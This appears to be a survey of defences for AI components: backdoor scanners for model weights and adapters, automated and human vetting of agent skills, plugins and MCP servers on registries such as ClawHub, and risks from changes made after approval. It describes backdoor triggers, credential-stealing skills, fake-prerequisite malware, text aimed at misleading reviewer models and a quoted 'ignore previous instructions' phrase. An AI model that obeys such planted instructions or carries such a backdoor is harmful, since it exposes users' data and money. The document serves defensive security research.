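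BAIT, an earlier scanner, reconstructs the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), it needs only the model's output probabilities and took first place in TrojAI's language-model competition. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it found 77% of their backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 83% for their own scanner. BAIT can't detect a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, because the response differs for each request. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most methods for checking a whole model also focus on fixed responses.

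Finding a backdoor's trigger is easier when the defender knows which behaviour to look for, but it is still difficult. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and gave the defender this knowledge. One method tried each of about 24,000 candidate strings on some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the behaviour appeared. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. Three other methods, which adjust a prompt step by step to produce the behaviour, never found the trigger. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals without using the backdoor.

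In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows the harmful action. They searched for triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and recovered them in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

### Examining activations and weights

While a model processes text, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. A simple classifier, or probe, can learn to recognise the activations that appear when a backdoor is about to act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC above 99% on models that researchers had backdoored for the purpose. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The paper warns that a different model, or an attacker who knows about the probe, may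 not produce the same pattern.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers knew the triggers beforehand. Probes can work without that knowledge, but they have nothing to detect until somebody enters the trigger. They are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to screening it at upload.

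If the original model is available, a reviewer can look for what fine-tuning changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of turning the differences between two models into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. They tested the methods on 12 backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best method, which compares weights, ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten for 11 of the 12.

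The researchers chose the words to look for in advance, so this score compares methods and does not show how often an auditor would notice a backdoor. They also trained harmless models on the same prompts and found that some apparent detections were only signs of ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker who prepared for the comparison could evade either the methods that examine weights or those that examine activations and outputs, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion. The comparison also requires the clean original model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that users who download a model frequently lack the original, and a dishonest publisher can name the wrong model as the original.

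Zeng and colleagues tested two ways of examining weights without an original to compare them with. They first asked AI agents to inspect 114 models altered by their attack and 103 unaltered ones, with up to two hours for each. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the altered models and wrongly flagged only one unaltered model, but it gave no verdict on any of the other unaltered ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the altered models and wrongly flagged two unaltered ones, but it judged 41% of the altered models to be unaltered.

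The researchers then built an automatic detector using the agents' observations and their own knowledge of the attack. It flagged 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the altered models came from the same attack on three original models, so these figures do not show how well the detector would find other backdoors.

| Method | Models tested | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged | What the defender needs |
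|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed responses | 41 backdoored, 13 clean | 88% | 0% | The weights and a score suited to the behaviour |
| Trying candidate strings (Hughes and colleagues) | Drawn from about 800 | All that worked well | No overall rate given | The feared behaviour and a list containing the trigger |
| Comparison with the original (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | 12 backdoored | A telling word in the top ten for 11 of 12 | No rate given | The original model |
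| Automatic weight detector (Zeng and colleagues) | 35 altered, 31 clean | 91.4% | 9.7% | Examples of the same attack |

If Hugging Face ran the automatic weight detector on 3 million models and the detector performed as it did in the study, it would flag about 290,000 clean models. If 300 of the 3 million contained this kind of backdoor, the detector would find about 274 of them and raise more than a thousand false alarms for each one it found.

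A flagged model may also have a real weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Attackers can sometimes exploit these natural trojans. A registry that detects such a weakness has good reason to warn users, but not to accuse the publisher of malice.

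### Adapters and altered copies

Many people share adapters instead of whole models. An adapter is a small file of changes to a base model's weights, usually made with a method called LoRA. An adapter can contain a backdoor just as a full model can, but it is easier to examine because it is small and contains only the changes. A reviewer does not have to work out how fine-tuning changed the original weights.

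*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers that summarise how it changes the model's weights. Using these numbers, a simple classifier separated harmless from poisoned adapters with 100% accuracy on three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The classifier doesn't need to run the model, so a registry could screen thousands of adapters with little compute. But the researchers trained it on adapters they had labelled as harmless or poisoned, so it might miss an attack that leaves a different pattern in the weights.

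Adapters for image generators allow another approach. *TokenScanner* (2026) tries every token in the vocabulary and looks for those that change the images suspiciously. Testing tokens one at a time keeps the search practical, and it can still reveal longer triggers because fragments of a trigger and tokens with similar meanings often activate the backdoor too.

Testing one model file gives only weak evidence about altered copies of it. Compression can change some of a model's answers, and the person compressing it could also add a backdoor. Reviewers can seldom repeat the compression exactly, but comparing the copy with the original may still help. Zeng and colleagues note that compression and fine-tuning change many weights, whereas their attack changes a few groups of weights by a large amount.

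According to *You Are the Trigger*, fine-tuning can trigger a backdoor in the original model, so the model may behave normally until a user trains it further. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* studies backdoors that depend on merging, which means combining the weights of two or more models. A behavioural test at upload could pass such a model because the harmful behaviour does not exist yet. Users who alter a model therefore need to test the version they will run.

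### Whether registries run these tests

No registry appears to test weights for backdoors at upload. The scans Hugging Face displays check for malware and dangerous code. Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, but presents this as a defence against malicious code, separate from its research on backdoors. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, describes a common path in which someone publishes a model on a public registry and a user connects it to tools, possibly without anyone having screened the weights.

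Zeng and colleagues recommend that registries have AI agents audit every model, compare it with its declared original and show users the result before they download it. At two hours per model, auditing the more than 3,000 models that Hugging Face gains each day would require about 250 agents running around the clock. A large company could afford that, but people would also have to review the false alarms. A registry could start with the most downloaded models and with adapters, which are cheaper to check. It would have to state which kinds of backdoor each test can find, because a plain "no backdoor found" badge would imply far more certainty than any of these methods can provide.

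## Automated scanning of skills and plugins

A skill is easier to inspect than model weights because most of it is plain language. But a reviewer who understands all of it may still not know whether it is safe, because its effect depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

### Why a readable skill is hard to judge

An attacker can spread harmful instructions across several files that each look reasonable. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that claims to diagnose remote-access problems. Its SKILL.md file tells the agent to gather diagnostic information, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to that information, and a script uploads everything to a server. Real support tools also gather and upload files, so the theft becomes clear only when a reviewer connects the three files and asks why the tool needs those credentials.

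The same capability can be legitimate in one skill and abusive in another. Koc and colleagues mention a fitness-tracker skill that ClawHub rated clean, although it handles health data and login tokens, because the skill openly offers that access. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a calculator skill that gave an outsider control of the user's machine, which a calculator does not need to do.

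A scanner that looks only for dangerous patterns cannot distinguish malicious from legitimate uses of the same commands. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, built such a scanner and tested it on malicious skills they had made themselves. It detected 26 of 28 skills that sent data to an outsider, but none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files, because those used the same commands as an ordinary clean-up tool. It caught 5 of 12 skills that manipulated the agent through plain language. This is a serious gap because most of the danger in real attacks is in the text. In the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues studied, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in program code.

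### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early February 2026, publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old, according to Snyk (2026). The registry did not review skills for security. The security company Koi had an OpenClaw agent audit all 2,857 skills then on the site, and a researcher validated its findings. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills found to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

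The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation whose "prerequisites" section told the user to first install another program, which was the malware. On macOS it stole passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents, and on Windows it recorded keystrokes. Because the malware was stored elsewhere, the skills themselves contained little for an antivirus program to find.

The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 imitations of ClawHub's own command-line tool, including the "clawhub" skill that Snyk had documented. The six malicious skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two did the job they advertised but had a backdoor in their working code, and a supposed weather tool sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address.

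By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than double its earlier count. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%. The early findings prompted ClawHub to add automated scanning, according to Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

### How ClawHub's pipeline works

Koc and colleagues describe the system as it stood at the end of May 2026. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which built much of it. A new skill passes through these steps:

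1. The publisher uploads the skill's files or links to their source.
2. Three scanners examine the skill.
3. A review called ClawScan, in which a language model makes the decision, weighs the scanners' results together with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. It rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.
4. The same review writes a skill card that summarises what the skill does and what the review found.
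5. The registry signs the skill. This step was only a proposal.

The scanners look for different things:

| Scanner | What it examines | What it tends to miss | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus and reputation services | Harmful instructions to the agent | 5,225 (7.75%) |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords or dangerous commands | Whether the skill's purpose justifies them | 4,434 (6.57%) |
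| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Instructions and requested permissions, partly with a language model | Known malware, and what happens when the skill runs | 32,856 (48.71%) |

SkillSpector flags many skills because it warns about what a skill could do. For example, NVIDIA designed it to detect when a skill requests broader access than its purpose requires. Its findings alone do not block publication, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

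Every published skill now has a skill card. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies the cards' contents rather than relying on the publisher's description. In July the project also publicly released its scanning software. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) lets users choose the scanners and the reviewing model and compare the results on several benchmarks. Outside researchers can now look for weaknesses in the method, but attackers can also use the software to test malicious skills before uploading them.

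### What the pipeline found

Koc and colleagues published the results for 67,453 skills. ClawScan rated 41,743 (61.9%) clean, 25,504 (37.8%) suspicious and 206 (0.3%) malicious. "Suspicious" means a user should review the skill before trusting it. The label covers vague descriptions and excessive permissions as well as possible attacks. A warning on more than a third of a registry does little to help users choose.

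These verdicts are automated labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them, and Koc and colleagues did not publish human judgements to compare them with. They acknowledge that a different model could set a different boundary between clean and suspicious. GPT-5.5 also received the scanners' results as input, so a match between a scanner and the final verdict does not independently confirm either.

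The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 29,153 (81.9%) were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the dataset.

VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and static analysis flagged 4,434. The two groups share 586 skills, or 6.5% of the 9,073 different skills flagged in total. If each method had flagged the same number of skills at random, the overlap would have been about 343, so their agreement is better than chance, but not by much.

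Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they specialise. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the suspicious skills but only 6.8% of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious ones. But 192 of the 206 malicious skills had no SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector flagged the other 14. Its low rate therefore reflects missing results more than its ability to detect malicious skills.

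On these figures, a registry that acted only when two scanners agreed would miss most of the 206 malicious skills, though it might have fewer false alarms. The three scanners raised 190 flags on 156 of the skills, so at most 34 had flags from more than one scanner. The remaining 50 had no flags, and ClawScan based its verdicts on other information, such as where the skill came from.

Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement when they compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but all five flagged only 33.

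### Checking a skill against its project

A skill that probes a network for weaknesses looks alarming by itself but ordinary in a collection of security-testing tools. Holzbauer and colleagues used the surrounding repository as context to re-examine skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 review had rated high risk. They randomly sampled 3,000 of these skills and could download the repositories for 2,887.

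A language model then compared each skill with the repository's README file and up to three other files. In about 72% of cases, the skill's subject at least moderately matched the repository's. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The researchers concluded that scanners greatly overestimate the danger when they examine skills in isolation.

This is good evidence that most of the alerts were false alarms, but it does not show that only 0.52% of the skills were malicious. In the 15 cases, the repository itself looked suspicious, so a harmful skill in a respectable-looking project would have passed. An attacker could also write a README to match the skill. The study excluded ClawHub, the target of ClawHavoc, because its skills lack the necessary link to a GitHub repository.

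The manual check was also small. Two researchers examined the 18 repositories still available from a sample of 20 and judged them all harmless, but the true share of harmful repositories could still be as high as 15% (at 95% confidence). The method is still useful for deciding which alerts people should examine first, especially because it costs about one cent per skill. Skills.sh could check all 12,004 skills its scanners had flagged for less than $120.

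### Watching what a skill does

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that index GitHub repositories. They used pattern matching and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 suspicious skills. They ran each of these several times in an isolated container that held fake passwords, and they recorded its network connections and file access.

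In 762 cases the skill did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers reviewed these cases and confirmed that 157 skills, or 0.16% of the original collection, were malicious. The registries removed all 157. One person or group produced 54.1% of them, mostly by imitating well-known brands.

The true number is probably higher. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns, and each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. They later examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates. About 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session to work, which suggests the tests missed nearly 80 such attacks among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% contained triggers that did not activate during the test, so the test could not show what those skills would eventually do.

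Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Wang and colleagues could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, and the published detection software found just 6 of them. The skills may have stopped showing harmful behaviour because the servers they relied on had gone offline.

Wang and colleagues' detector traces how information moves between a skill's files, for example from a password file to an upload. It flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and human reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27% of the total. This is probably an underestimate, because nobody reviewed the skills the detector had passed.

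### Why published rates run from below 1% to 46.8%

Much of the variation comes from what each study counts. Snyk's ToxicSkills study, which reports the same scan as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, found a security flaw of some kind in 1,467 skills (36.82%). A flaw could be as minor as reading outside web pages. The scan found prompt injection (text that manipulates an AI model) in 2.6% of the skills, and human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. The study's title confuses these counts, giving "1467 malicious payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills.

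| Source | Where | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two GitHub indexes | 0.16% | Harmful behaviour that reviewers confirmed |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries | 0.27% | Skills that one detector flagged and reviewers confirmed |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, May | 0.3% | Automated "malicious" verdicts |
| Snyk | ClawHub, February | 1.9% | Malicious skills that reviewers confirmed |
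| Koi | ClawHub, early February | 11.9% | Malicious skills, nearly all from one campaign |
| Snyk | ClawHub, February | 13.4% | At least one critical flaw |
| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, May | 38.1% | "Suspicious" or "malicious" verdicts |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, March | 46.8% | Skills that the registry's scanners reported as suspicious |

Studies of the same registry can also disagree about what is malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, identified 49 (1.9%) as likely malicious, although Koi found 341 when the registry was only slightly larger. Unit 42 cites an estimate from the early weeks by the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious code or instructions in about 17% of the skills it analysed.

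Duplicates can greatly inflate counts of malicious skills. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's history, but only 100 remained after they removed duplicates. One attacker with a script can therefore raise the malicious share of a registry's skills by several percentage points in a few days, and the share falls once the registry deletes the copies.

The share of skills that a scanner flags can change greatly within a few months. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills with results in Holzbauer and colleagues' March data, but only 8.0% of those with results in Koc and colleagues' May data. The registry had added tens of thousands of skills in the meantime, and the scanner or the way ClawHub reported its results may also have changed.

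The high figures are best read as the share of skills that deserve a closer look. Studies that confirmed individual cases across several registries found well under 1% of skills to be malicious, though the share on ClawHub was much higher during ClawHavoc.

### How often an alert is right

Suppose the 206 skills ClawHub rated malicious are the only malicious ones among the 67,453, and a scanner catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. These error rates are invented for illustration.

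- The scanner catches about 185 of the 206 malicious skills.
- It also flags about 6,725 of the 67,247 harmless ones.
- It is therefore right in 185 of 6,910 alerts, or 2.7%.

At ten minutes per alert, reviewers would spend about 1,150 hours finding those 185 skills. Catching every malicious skill would raise the share of correct alerts only to 3.0%, whereas reducing the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to about 22%. For a registry with few attackers, fewer false alarms matter more than a slightly better detection rate.

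The same scanner's alerts would have been correct much more often in early February, about 55% of the time, because 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. When an attack ends and fewer skills are malicious, a useful scanner may become a nuisance even if its error rates stay the same.

### Tests on known malicious skills

Measuring scanners' error rates requires skills already known to be malicious or harmless. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks, 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners, and a language model generated the other 3,214 by adding known attack methods to ordinary skills.

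The researchers ran every generated skill with an agent in an isolated environment, checked what happened, and kept only the skills that passed. For attacks through code, passing usually meant that the monitoring software had recorded the harmful action. The standard was looser for prompt injection, because a skill also passed if the agent recognised the attack and refused to follow it.

Testing only on real attacks would have given a misleading picture. About 86% of the 703 real skills used the fake-prerequisite method seen in ClawHavoc, and two accounts had published 81% of them. A scanner that recognised this one method could do very well on real attacks and still miss most other kinds:

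| Scanner | Real attacks found | All malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 98.2% | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| VirusTotal | 87.9% | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk | 77.2% | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 74.0% | 86.6% | 15.5% |

VirusTotal's false-positive rate is low partly because of how the researchers chose the harmless skills. They took ClawHub's most-downloaded skills, which had already passed the registry's screening, and that screening includes VirusTotal.

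A scanner from the software company Sentry that uses a language model performed best overall. It found 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 23.4% of the harmless ones. At those rates, only about 1.3% of its alerts on ClawHub would be correct. VirusTotal would be correct in about 40% of its alerts but would miss roughly 160 of the 206 malicious skills.

Most scanners did worst on attacks that consisted only of instructions. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of code-based attacks but 74.8% of prompt injections, and only 35.8% of skills designed to insert biased or false content into an agent's answers. Ordinary skills also tell an agent what role to play and how to respond, so the scanner has to determine whether those instructions serve the user.

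The choice of language model can change the results considerably. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on 200 skills with five different models. Depending on the model, it found 70% to 95% of the malicious skills and flagged 5% to 24% of the harmless ones. A registry that replaces its reviewing model therefore needs to test the whole system again, because the same skill may get a different result.

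Newer detectors still perform less well on some real attacks. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model that can run on a company's own computers, so the company does not have to send private skills to an outside service. The detector had an F1 score of 0.905 on MalSkillBench but 0.807 on a benchmark built around the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of malicious skills found, and its maximum is 1. The detector took about 20 to 30 seconds per skill.

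Chen and colleagues estimate that a registry could cut the cost of review about fiftyfold by running a fast pattern scanner first and sending only the suspicious skills to a language model. But the language model would never check attacks that the scanner had missed, such as the file-destroying skills in their test. Registries could reduce this risk by also sending a random sample of apparently clean skills for full review.

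### What still got through

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, after scanning had begun, and found five harmful skills that the registry had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for financial traders and used the same fake-prerequisite method as ClawHavoc. In mid-May, ClawHub's automated audit listed one as passed and had no verdict for the other. The attackers used new servers and a different data-stealing program, but the wording of the fake prerequisite resembled that in more than 300 earlier skills.

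Another was omnicogg, the skill that JFrog had reported in March. It was still available in mid-May with a clean result from VirusTotal. One of its files was larger than many scanners will process, so those scanners could miss the harmful part. A registry should treat an incomplete scan as a reason for review, as with model files that a scanner cannot open.

The other two skills made money from the agent's decisions. One was presented as a financial adviser and directed the agent to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The skill fetched its product list from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to support the launch of a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price. An antivirus program has little to detect in either case because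 the harm comes from what the agent recommends or buys.

ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts involved. Unit 42 did not estimate how many others remained, so the five show which kinds of attack could pass but not how often they did. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of scale, having confirmed 262 previously unreported malicious skills on three registries that use scanners (ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory). However, the registries had not yet responded to their reports.

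Attackers can include text in a skill to influence a language model that reviews it, as they can with pickle files. Wang and colleagues warn that such text can mislead language-model scanners, including their own. This matters for ClawHub because a language model makes its final decision.

One precaution is to separate collecting evidence from judging it. In Ou and colleagues' detector, conventional programs collect evidence from the skill's files and pass a structured report to the model that makes the final judgement. This gives an attacker less room to address the model directly, but the report still quotes parts of the skill. A registry can also treat an attempt to influence the reviewer as evidence against the skill. Koc and colleagues mention a skill that contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and also had a VirusTotal detection. ClawHub left it rated suspicious until a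 person could review it.

### Plugins and MCP servers

There is much less evidence about scanning plugins. The studies above measured skills, and Liu and colleagues deliberately left out MCP servers because they work differently. SkillSpector does report problems related to MCP. Its most common warning, on 9,641 ClawHub skills, was that a skill appeared to request more access to tools than it needed. Another 5,084 skills received a warning about "tool poisoning", which means manipulating an agent through a tool's description. These figures cover skills that use such tools and don't measure how many MCP servers are malicious.

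Snyk's free scanner, mcp-scan, can check both skills and the MCP servers in a user's settings. Snyk has published detection results for skills, but those results do not measure how well the scanner works on MCP servers.

A local MCP server is ordinary software, so general package scanners can examine its code, but their results on skills show that this is not enough. Guo and colleagues found that GuardDog, a package scanner from Datadog, detected only 15.4% of malicious skills. Microsoft's OSSGadget detected 97.3% but also flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Package scanners may do better on servers, which are mostly code, but they were not designed to judge whether a tool's description would mislead an agent.

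A remote server is harder to check because its code stays on the operator's machines. A scanner can read the tool descriptions and send test requests, but it cannot detect what the operator does with the data the server receives.

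## Human review, and changes made after approval

A person can often judge better than a scanner whether a component's behaviour fits its stated purpose. Koc and colleagues argue that disputed skills frequently need such judgement. But some registries list components that no person has examined, and when people do review one, their approval covers only what they saw during the review.

### What registries require before listing

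Hugging Face publishes a model as soon as someone with an account uploads it, without anyone approving it first. A model's presence on the site is therefore not evidence that it is safe.

ClawHub is also open to any publisher, but its scanners examine each skill before listing. People review a skill when there are signs of a problem. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, users can report a component, and a severe finding can keep it hidden until the registry resolves the case. A component that gets through receives an audit status and a separate risk level, which describes how much power it has when it works as intended. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* calls a "Pass" reassuring but tells users not to let it replace their own judgement.

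Skills Directory moderates submissions and grades each skill automatically. Its *Every Skill is Scanned Before You See It* describes more than 50 detection rules. A skill starts with 100 points and loses 25 for a critical finding, 15 for a high-severity one and less for minor ones. By default the site shows only skills with at least 90 points, but 94% of all skills reach that score. A low-confidence finding carries half the usual penalty, so a skill whose only finding is high-severity but low-confidence scores 92.5 and is still shown. It is unclear what the moderators check beyond the automatic grade.

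OpenAI and Anthropic run more selective directories. OpenAI opened submissions of ChatGPT apps on 17 December 2025, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), and now has a plugin directory shared by ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. For a plugin with an MCP server, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* asks the publisher for:

- a verified identity, as an individual or a business
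- proof of control over the server's web domain
- a test account with sample data, if the plugin requires a login
- five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not
- a video that demonstrates those cases

Software scans a plugin's skills and its server's tools, and then a review team tests the plugin. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also require a privacy policy and tool descriptions that match what the tools do. A publisher may not offer a general-purpose tool that gives the model access to operations not listed separately, because reviewers could not examine those operations.

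These tests are better evidence that a plugin works than that it is safe. The publisher writes the test cases, and even if eight tests were chosen at random and all passed, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 31%, at 95% confidence. The publisher also supplies the test account, so a dishonest publisher could program the server to detect that account and hide bad behaviour from reviewers. Reviewers could reduce this risk by repeating some tests from an ordinary account.

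Anthropic lists remote MCP servers as "connectors" and reviews them separately from plugins. It scans each submitted server automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. Software then selects connectors that seem highly useful, and these go through a slower "Verified" review in which people test every tool. Anthropic tells users that the Verified label "isn't a security audit" and that a connector's developer can change its tools after the review. The company used to promise more, as earlier wording in its *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security".

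Anthropic's (2026) directory policy covers connectors, plugins and skills. It requires verified contact details, documentation, a test account and at least three working examples. It also bans hidden instructions and any software that directs Claude to fetch instructions from an outside source.

Anthropic takes plugins from GitHub and checks that the submitter has permission to change the repository. It scans every version, and a reviewer reads any that the scan holds back. By default, a reviewer must also publish each version that passes. Anthropic says a skill can enter the directory only as part of a plugin. Some plugins carry an "Anthropic Verified" badge to show that they had additional review, but Anthropic warns that there are limits to what it can review.

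Neither company appears to have published how many harmful submissions its reviewers catch or miss, so outsiders cannot compare the reviewers' error rates with those of scanners.

### How many reviewers a registry would need

Between 9 March and 31 May 2026, ClawHub had a net gain of about 591 skills a day, or 4,138 a week. If each reviewer spends 30 hours a week on reviews, the number of reviewers needed is the number of skills per week times the hours per skill, divided by 30.

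| What people review | Skills per week | Reviewers at 10 minutes each | Reviewers at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new skill | 4,138 | 23 | 69 |
| Every new skill and update | 11,494 | 64 | 192 |
| New skills rated suspicious or malicious | 1,577 | 9 | 26 |
| New skills whose automated verdict has low or medium confidence | 534 | 3 | 9 |

The review times are assumptions, and the net gain leaves out skills that ClawHub added and then deleted. The second row is the least certain because the estimate treats source records as successive versions of a skill. Koc and colleagues had 187,423 of these records for the 67,478 skills on ClawHub at the end of May, or about 2.8 each. The last two rows assume that new skills receive the same mix of verdicts as existing ones.

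A large company could pay for any of these teams, but a free project might be able to staff only the smallest. That team would depend on the reviewing model to flag uncertain verdicts accurately. ClawHub's automated review marked 87.1% of its verdicts as high confidence, and a human reviewer would never see a malicious skill that received a high-confidence "clean" verdict.

Hugging Face gains more than 3,000 models each day. It would need at least 350 reviewers to spend half an hour on each one. In that time, they could read the model card and custom code, but they would learn very little about the weights.

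Reviewers can also disagree with each other. The two researchers who checked repositories for Holzbauer and colleagues agreed that all were harmless but differed more on how mature each project was. Koc and colleagues suggest that a future human-labelled dataset should record a skill's purpose, behaviour, privileges and data destinations separately instead of forcing reviewers to choose one label. A registry could do the same to see whether reviewers disagree about what a skill does or only about whether its description discloses enough.

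### How an approved component can change

Earlier stores had trouble with changes after approval too. Lentzsch and colleagues studied 90,194 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. According to Koc and colleagues, they found weak vetting, publication under arbitrary developer names, and changes that developers made on their own servers after approval. Iqbal and colleagues evaluated the ChatGPT plugins of the time and raised privacy and safety concerns, which stemmed from outside authorship and reliance on plain-language descriptions. Both studies predate today's directories, which now verify publishers more carefully, but a remote MCP server leaves its developer with the same freedom that Alexa developers had:

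1. The developer gives the directory the server's web address.
2. The directory's software asks the server for its tools and receives the name, description and input format of each one.
3. Reviewers call the tools and judge the responses.
4. After approval, users' agents send requests to the same address, where the developer can now run different code.

Red Hat (2026) points out that changing what a server returns requires no commit, so it passes no review and triggers no automated tests.

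After approval, the developer can change a tool's description, its behaviour or both. A directory can detect a new description by comparing it with the old one, but it may not detect a change in behaviour alone. For example, a tool for searching notes could start saving every search, or add hidden instructions to its results, while keeping the same description.

A component that runs on the user's machine can change through an ordinary update. In September 2025 Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial npm package for sending email through the Postmark service, was secretly copying every message to an outside address. The package's first 15 versions had worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added the line of code that made the copies, so a review of any earlier version would not have found it.

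### Frozen versions, renewed review and alerts

According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, the directory previously stored reviewed copies of a plugin's skills and tool information. Developers had to submit a new version for review to change either.

This prevented silent changes to the descriptions but slowed honest developers. In the forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez had edited one tool description and could not get the new text to appear in ChatGPT, even after reinstalling the plugin. The reply was that the edit needed a new scan and review. Renaming or removing a tool could also break the published version, because ChatGPT would keep requesting the tool by its old name.

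OpenAI has since replaced much of this review with automated checks. It now scans each hosted server daily and applies changes to the server's tools if they pass. If a change fails, the previously approved description stays in use, and new tools remain unavailable until approved. The developer can correct the problem or appeal to the review team. Changes to a plugin's skills still need a new upload. Developers can now correct a description without waiting for a human reviewer, but an attacker's new description also only has to pass the automated checks.

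Anthropic's plugin directory keeps serving the last published version of a plugin while it checks a new one. Anthropic can allow later versions to go live automatically once they pass a security scan. If a version fails the scan, the directory holds all later versions until a reviewer clears the plugin. This makes it harder for an attacker to keep submitting small variations until one passes.

Alerts about changes leave the decision to the user. In ChatGPT workspaces for organisations, an administrator who refreshes a connector can compare the old and new versions of its actions, and new actions are off by default. This takes the directory almost no work, but the administrator has to recognise a dangerous edit. People who see many harmless alerts may also start approving changes without reading them.

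The three remedies protect against different changes:

| Remedy | New tool description | New code in a downloaded package | New behaviour on a remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | Users keep the approved text | Users keep the approved code | No protection |
| Renewed review | Reviewers may catch it | Reviewers may catch it | No protection unless somebody repeats the tests |
| Alert about descriptions | Users may catch it | No protection | No protection |

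An alert for changed descriptions would not have caught postmark-mcp, because the harmful change was in the code. Freezing the version would have protected anyone who already had a harmless release, and a reviewer who compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have had a good chance of noticing the new line.

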